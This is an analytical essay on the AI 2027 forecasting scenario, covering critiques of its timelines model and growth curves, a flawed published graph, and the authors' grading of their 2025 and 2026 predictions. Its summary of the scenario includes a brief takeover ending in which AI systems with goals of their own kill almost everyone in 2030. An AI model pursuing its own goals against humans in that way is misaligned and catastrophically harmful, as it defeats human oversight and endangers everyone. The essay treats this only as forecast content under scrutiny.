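*AI 2027*'s authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that AI progress ran at about two-thirds of the speed in the scenario, and that most of what they wrote about that year was roughly right. That is a good result for such a detailed scenario, but its predictions for 2025 were its least surprising. The scenario is famous for its claims about 2027 and later, and an outside critic found serious faults in the model behind those claims.

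### The scenario and the model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the future of AI, along with several research supplements. One supplement, the timelines model, was a computer simulation of when AI could take over programming.

In the story, AI agents improve steadily, and by early 2026 they make a leading company's software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027, AI does nearly all of the company's programming, and China steals the model. AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it far surpasses the best people at every mental task. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. The authors thought the first ending was more likely.

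The AI 2027 team chose that year because it was Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when they started writing, not because their timelines model produced it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland explained that the team put its compute forecasts straight into the story but finished the timelines model late, when moving the plot to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. The model served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. These views are consistent because a long tail of later possibilities pushes the median past the most likely year.

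### Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions

Readers took the scenario seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written an earlier one. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, an account of how AI would develop over the next five years. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip sales to China in mid-2024 and an AI win at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. The team's own summary, which Manuel reproduces in a forum post also titled *AI 2027*, cites "previous forecasting successes" as one of the scenario's foundations.

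The 2021 post is evidence of foresight, but many people were making predictions about AI at the time, and this one became well known because it did well. Suppose that 100 people wrote such posts and five of them had unusual insight. If each of those five had a 50% chance of looking this accurate, and each of the others had a 5% chance, we would expect 2.5 successes from the first group and 4.75 from the second. A success would raise the chance that its author had unusual insight from 5% to about a third. This result is a good reason to read the author's next forecast, but not to accept it without checking the argument.

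The post also covered years in which AI improved quickly without taking over its own development. Someone could forecast such a period very well and still be wrong about what happens once AI does the research.

### titotal's criticism of the growth curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the timelines model and its code. It focuses on the forecast date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

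Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the model's main forecasters, used two methods. The simpler one started from METR's 80% time horizon, about 15 minutes in early 2025, and projected when it would reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated the required horizon at a month and a half of work, and Lifland at ten years.

The dispute was mostly about the shape of the projection. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings in the second case is:

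time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The answer never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years wherever it starts. The table applies both curves to the forecasters' targets. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out the model's other steps. The last row uses an absurd starting point instead of the real one.

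| Start and target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, starting with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original, delays the result by only eight months. When a Reddit user tried the same start in the full AI 2027 simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The horizon data therefore had some effect on the full model, through the exponential half of its simulations, but very little on its earliest dates.

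The choice of curve matters more because past data could not settle it. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal found two accelerating curves that fit them about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

AI 2027 supported the superexponential curve mainly with a conceptual argument. It suggested that a person who can do a one-week task needs few new skills to do a one-year task, so later doublings should be easier. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because the internet has many more tutorials and examples for short jobs than for long ones. Lifland also argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't show whether this will happen in 2028 or 2058.

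titotal found other problems. The "exponential" case also accelerated, because the model added a separate speed-up from AI helping with research. Running that speed-up backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had added 3–30%.

The second method, which the authors preferred, began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own dates instead. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Adjusting a fit by judgement is reasonable, but readers of the chart could easily have thought that the data determined the answer.

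### The published graph

The best-known graph of the forecast, on the *AI 2027* website, was also wrong. It showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it, and Kokotajlo pointed out that a new AI model's result fit the curve.

The curve did not come from the timelines model. Each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, rather than the model's 10%, and the authors chose that rate to make the curve reach roughly the right date. The first version also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, when METR had measured 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

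After titotal raised the problem, Lifland plotted simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the published curve was not typical of them. The authors apologised, and Lifland explained that he had meant to plot a real simulation but ran out of time before publication. The correct curve would have been lower in early 2025, so new AI models would have landed slightly above it. The error made the forecast look closer to the data than it was, and for months people compared new results with a curve that was not the forecasting model's prediction.

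### The authors' reply and the later model

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several mistakes. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth after titotal showed that the trend it relied on, a shrinking delay between developing and releasing a model, was evidence against such growth.

They did not accept the critique's main conclusion. They argued that nobody had a better model of AI timelines, and that a forecaster who refused to estimate anything without data would have to ignore important causes of progress. Their updated models still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but later edited the reply to accept that it might.

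In the discussion below the critique, one reader objected that "smart people with a good record find this plausible" is a different kind of evidence from an extrapolation of data. That objection seems right, and the authors accepted that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust it. But working on the model also changed their forecasts. In early 2025 it moved Kokotajlo's median to a date one year later, and it had already moved Lifland's to an earlier date.

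The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It relates time horizons to growth in computing power and better algorithms instead of to the calendar, so progress slows if investment does. It also allows a wide range of rates at which doubling times shorten, whereas the original fixed the rate at 10%. But Lifland now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, twice his earlier figure. He set the rate of shortening mainly by judging how much harder some task lengths are than others, before seeing what his answers implied, and gave only a little weight to past data. The new model accounts for uncertainty better but depends even more on superexponential growth, the assumption titotal disputed.

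In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs to replace programmers, and people disagree strongly about the curve. The group added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It now gives coding uplift the most weight.

The uplift method has a simple version. Subtract one from the uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that AI could replace programmers when uplift reached 20:

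time remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives spring 2028. An uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo takes from METR's second trial with programmers as something like a lower limit, gives early 2030. An uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives around August 2027. The method avoids the infinite curve, but nobody has measured its most important input well.

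Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is some reassurance, but the same people chose the parameters for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may still have been biased without noticing. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift figures.

### How the authors graded 2025

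In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantity. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

The valuation of the leading AI company shows how this works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the authors published the scenario in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. Using whole months:

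pace = time taken in the story / time taken in reality = 2 months / 6 months ≈ 0.33

Starting the count a month earlier would give 3/7 ≈ 0.43, close to the authors' figure of 0.44. Over such a short period, a small change in the starting date matters a lot. Valuations also jump when a company raises money. A few months later, in the comments on a Second Thoughts article, Lifland wrote that valuation was about on trend again, since *AI 2027* had predicted $1 trillion for April 2026 and reports put Anthropic near that level.

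Scores for other quantities varied widely:

| Prediction for 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, compared with the model's own trajectory | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the erroneous graph | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | about 1.16 |
| OpenAI's valuation | 0.44 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 0.17 |

The revenue figure follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

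The two results for time horizons use the same METR data. The higher one compares the data with a typical simulation from the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so it is a better test of the model. The lower one uses the graph the authors had shown people, which makes it a better test of what the public saw. The authors selected the typical simulation after publication, so it is a weaker test than a curve published in advance.

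The worst score, 17% for the speed-up of AI research, mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point. When METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, the AI 2027 team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the time of publication. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of the speed-up had only risen to about the level it had originally assumed at publication. Kokotajlo argued that the increase during the year was similar to the predicted one, so the score is harsh. The wrong starting point still matters, because a forecaster who thinks AI is already speeding up research will expect the later stages sooner. The team also had to estimate both the prediction and the outcome, because nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

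### Why the average is 65%

The headline figure of about 65% summarises several versions of a calculation, which gave results of 58–66%. Each version combined the scores within each category of predictions, then combined the categories. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ largely because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, where growth had mostly kept pace. The authors preferred averaging by category because they cared more about what AI could do with compute than about how much companies had. That reason is sensible, and the choice lowered their score, but averaging by category also gives a few uncertain numbers a lot of influence. With five equally weighted categories, changing one score from 17% to 100% raises the average by about 17 percentage points.

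The authors then used the pace to shift the story's dates. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those periods by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | spring 2029 |

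Using one kind of average instead of the other moves the start by about four months and the end by about half a year. The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting the 65% case for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The written predictions are harder to grade. The authors judged that most of them were on pace, including the claim that AI personal assistants would appear in 2025 but struggle to become popular. They admitted that some of the text was already true when they published it. They also recorded a miss because the story gave one company a lead of three to nine months, and they thought the real lead was at most two months.

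Readers disputed some of the grading's generous verdicts. In comments collected by the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that the scenario had companies "frequently" updating their models but never defined how often that was. Another objected to the authors' claim that AI's ability to help with bioweapons was on track, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards partly as a precaution, so the stronger safeguards did not show that their models had the predicted ability.

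The authors graded their own predictions, and an independent grader would have been better. But they published their spreadsheet, so others can recalculate the numerical scores, and they graded themselves strictly on valuation and research speed. Their judgement matters most in the written predictions, where fair readers could disagree.

### The 2026 results so far

In mid-2026, the authors repeated the exercise and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast.

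Some of the increase from 65% came from changes in what was graded and how. The newer grading left out older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss: *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The newer grading also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and treated public and internal AI separately when estimating AI's effect on research. Updating the list makes sense because the old deadlines had passed, but the two averages alone can't show that AI had sped up.

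AI 2027's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, according to its authors, but the one on mid-2026 had not. In the story, China merges its AI projects into a national effort, which apparently had not happened. The largest numerical error was about how important the public considers AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, although they believed people were paying much more attention to AI.

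The end of 2026 will be a harder test of the growth curve. In the model trajectory that closely matched 2025, AI reaches an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by December. In April, the highest figure METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would take 6.3 doublings, or one about every 40 days, which is more than twice as fast as the fastest trend METR published in January.

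METR's November results make it very likely that AI 2027's time-horizon forecast is wrong. They put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week. Since 80% horizons have recently been a tenth to a fifth as long as 50% horizons, this suggests an 80% horizon of four to eight hours. AI progress matched the forecast's superexponential curve in 2025, but this was weak evidence that it would follow the curve in 2026, because the curve starts slowly and then steepens.

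The prediction about research speed may do better. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. These are different measures, and METR's is partly a matter of opinion. Still, the research speed prediction, which had the worst score for 2025, now looks closer to correct than the prediction that had nearly the best score.

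### How the authors' own dates have moved

The authors have also changed their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

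| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The shift to later forecasts between April 2025 and January 2026 attracted the most press coverage. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The authors complained that several outlets had compared the old most likely year with a new median and presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years. His earlier forecast had not been a confident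 prediction of 2027, although the year in the project's title made that misunderstanding predictable.

Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's new task suite, strong results from recent models and the growing use of coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

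Revisions in both directions are a better sign than the one-way drift of dates in AI Impacts' surveys. The revisions also show how uncertain each date is. A few months of news moved the medians by a year and a half, so the difference between forecasts of 2028 and 2030 matters little.

### What the early results say about 2027

A commenter on the Second Thoughts article described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI keeps improving much as it has before, and another in which, starting in 2027, it suddenly learns to do most office work and to improve itself. People who reject the second story can still accept the first, so the first story's success gives them little reason to change their minds about the second.

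A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose someone gives the takeoff a 10% chance. They think the results for 2025 had a 60% chance of happening if a takeoff is coming and a 50% chance if it is not. After seeing the results, they should raise their estimate only to about 12%:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.12

The Second Thoughts article similarly argued that believers and sceptics would not disagree much about events until AI was already very powerful. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear before then, though people would need to look for it carefully. The most relevant evidence would be better measurements of how much AI speeds up research, because the takeoff depends on that feedback. Even if the speed-up were large, progress might soon run into limits such as a shortage of chips for experiments. In February 2026, AI 2027's authors expected that it would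 still be hard to tell by the end of the year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

In mid-2026, the authors made a change that could make their dates harder to check. They had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. This separates a technical question from a political one, but if governments do step in, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.
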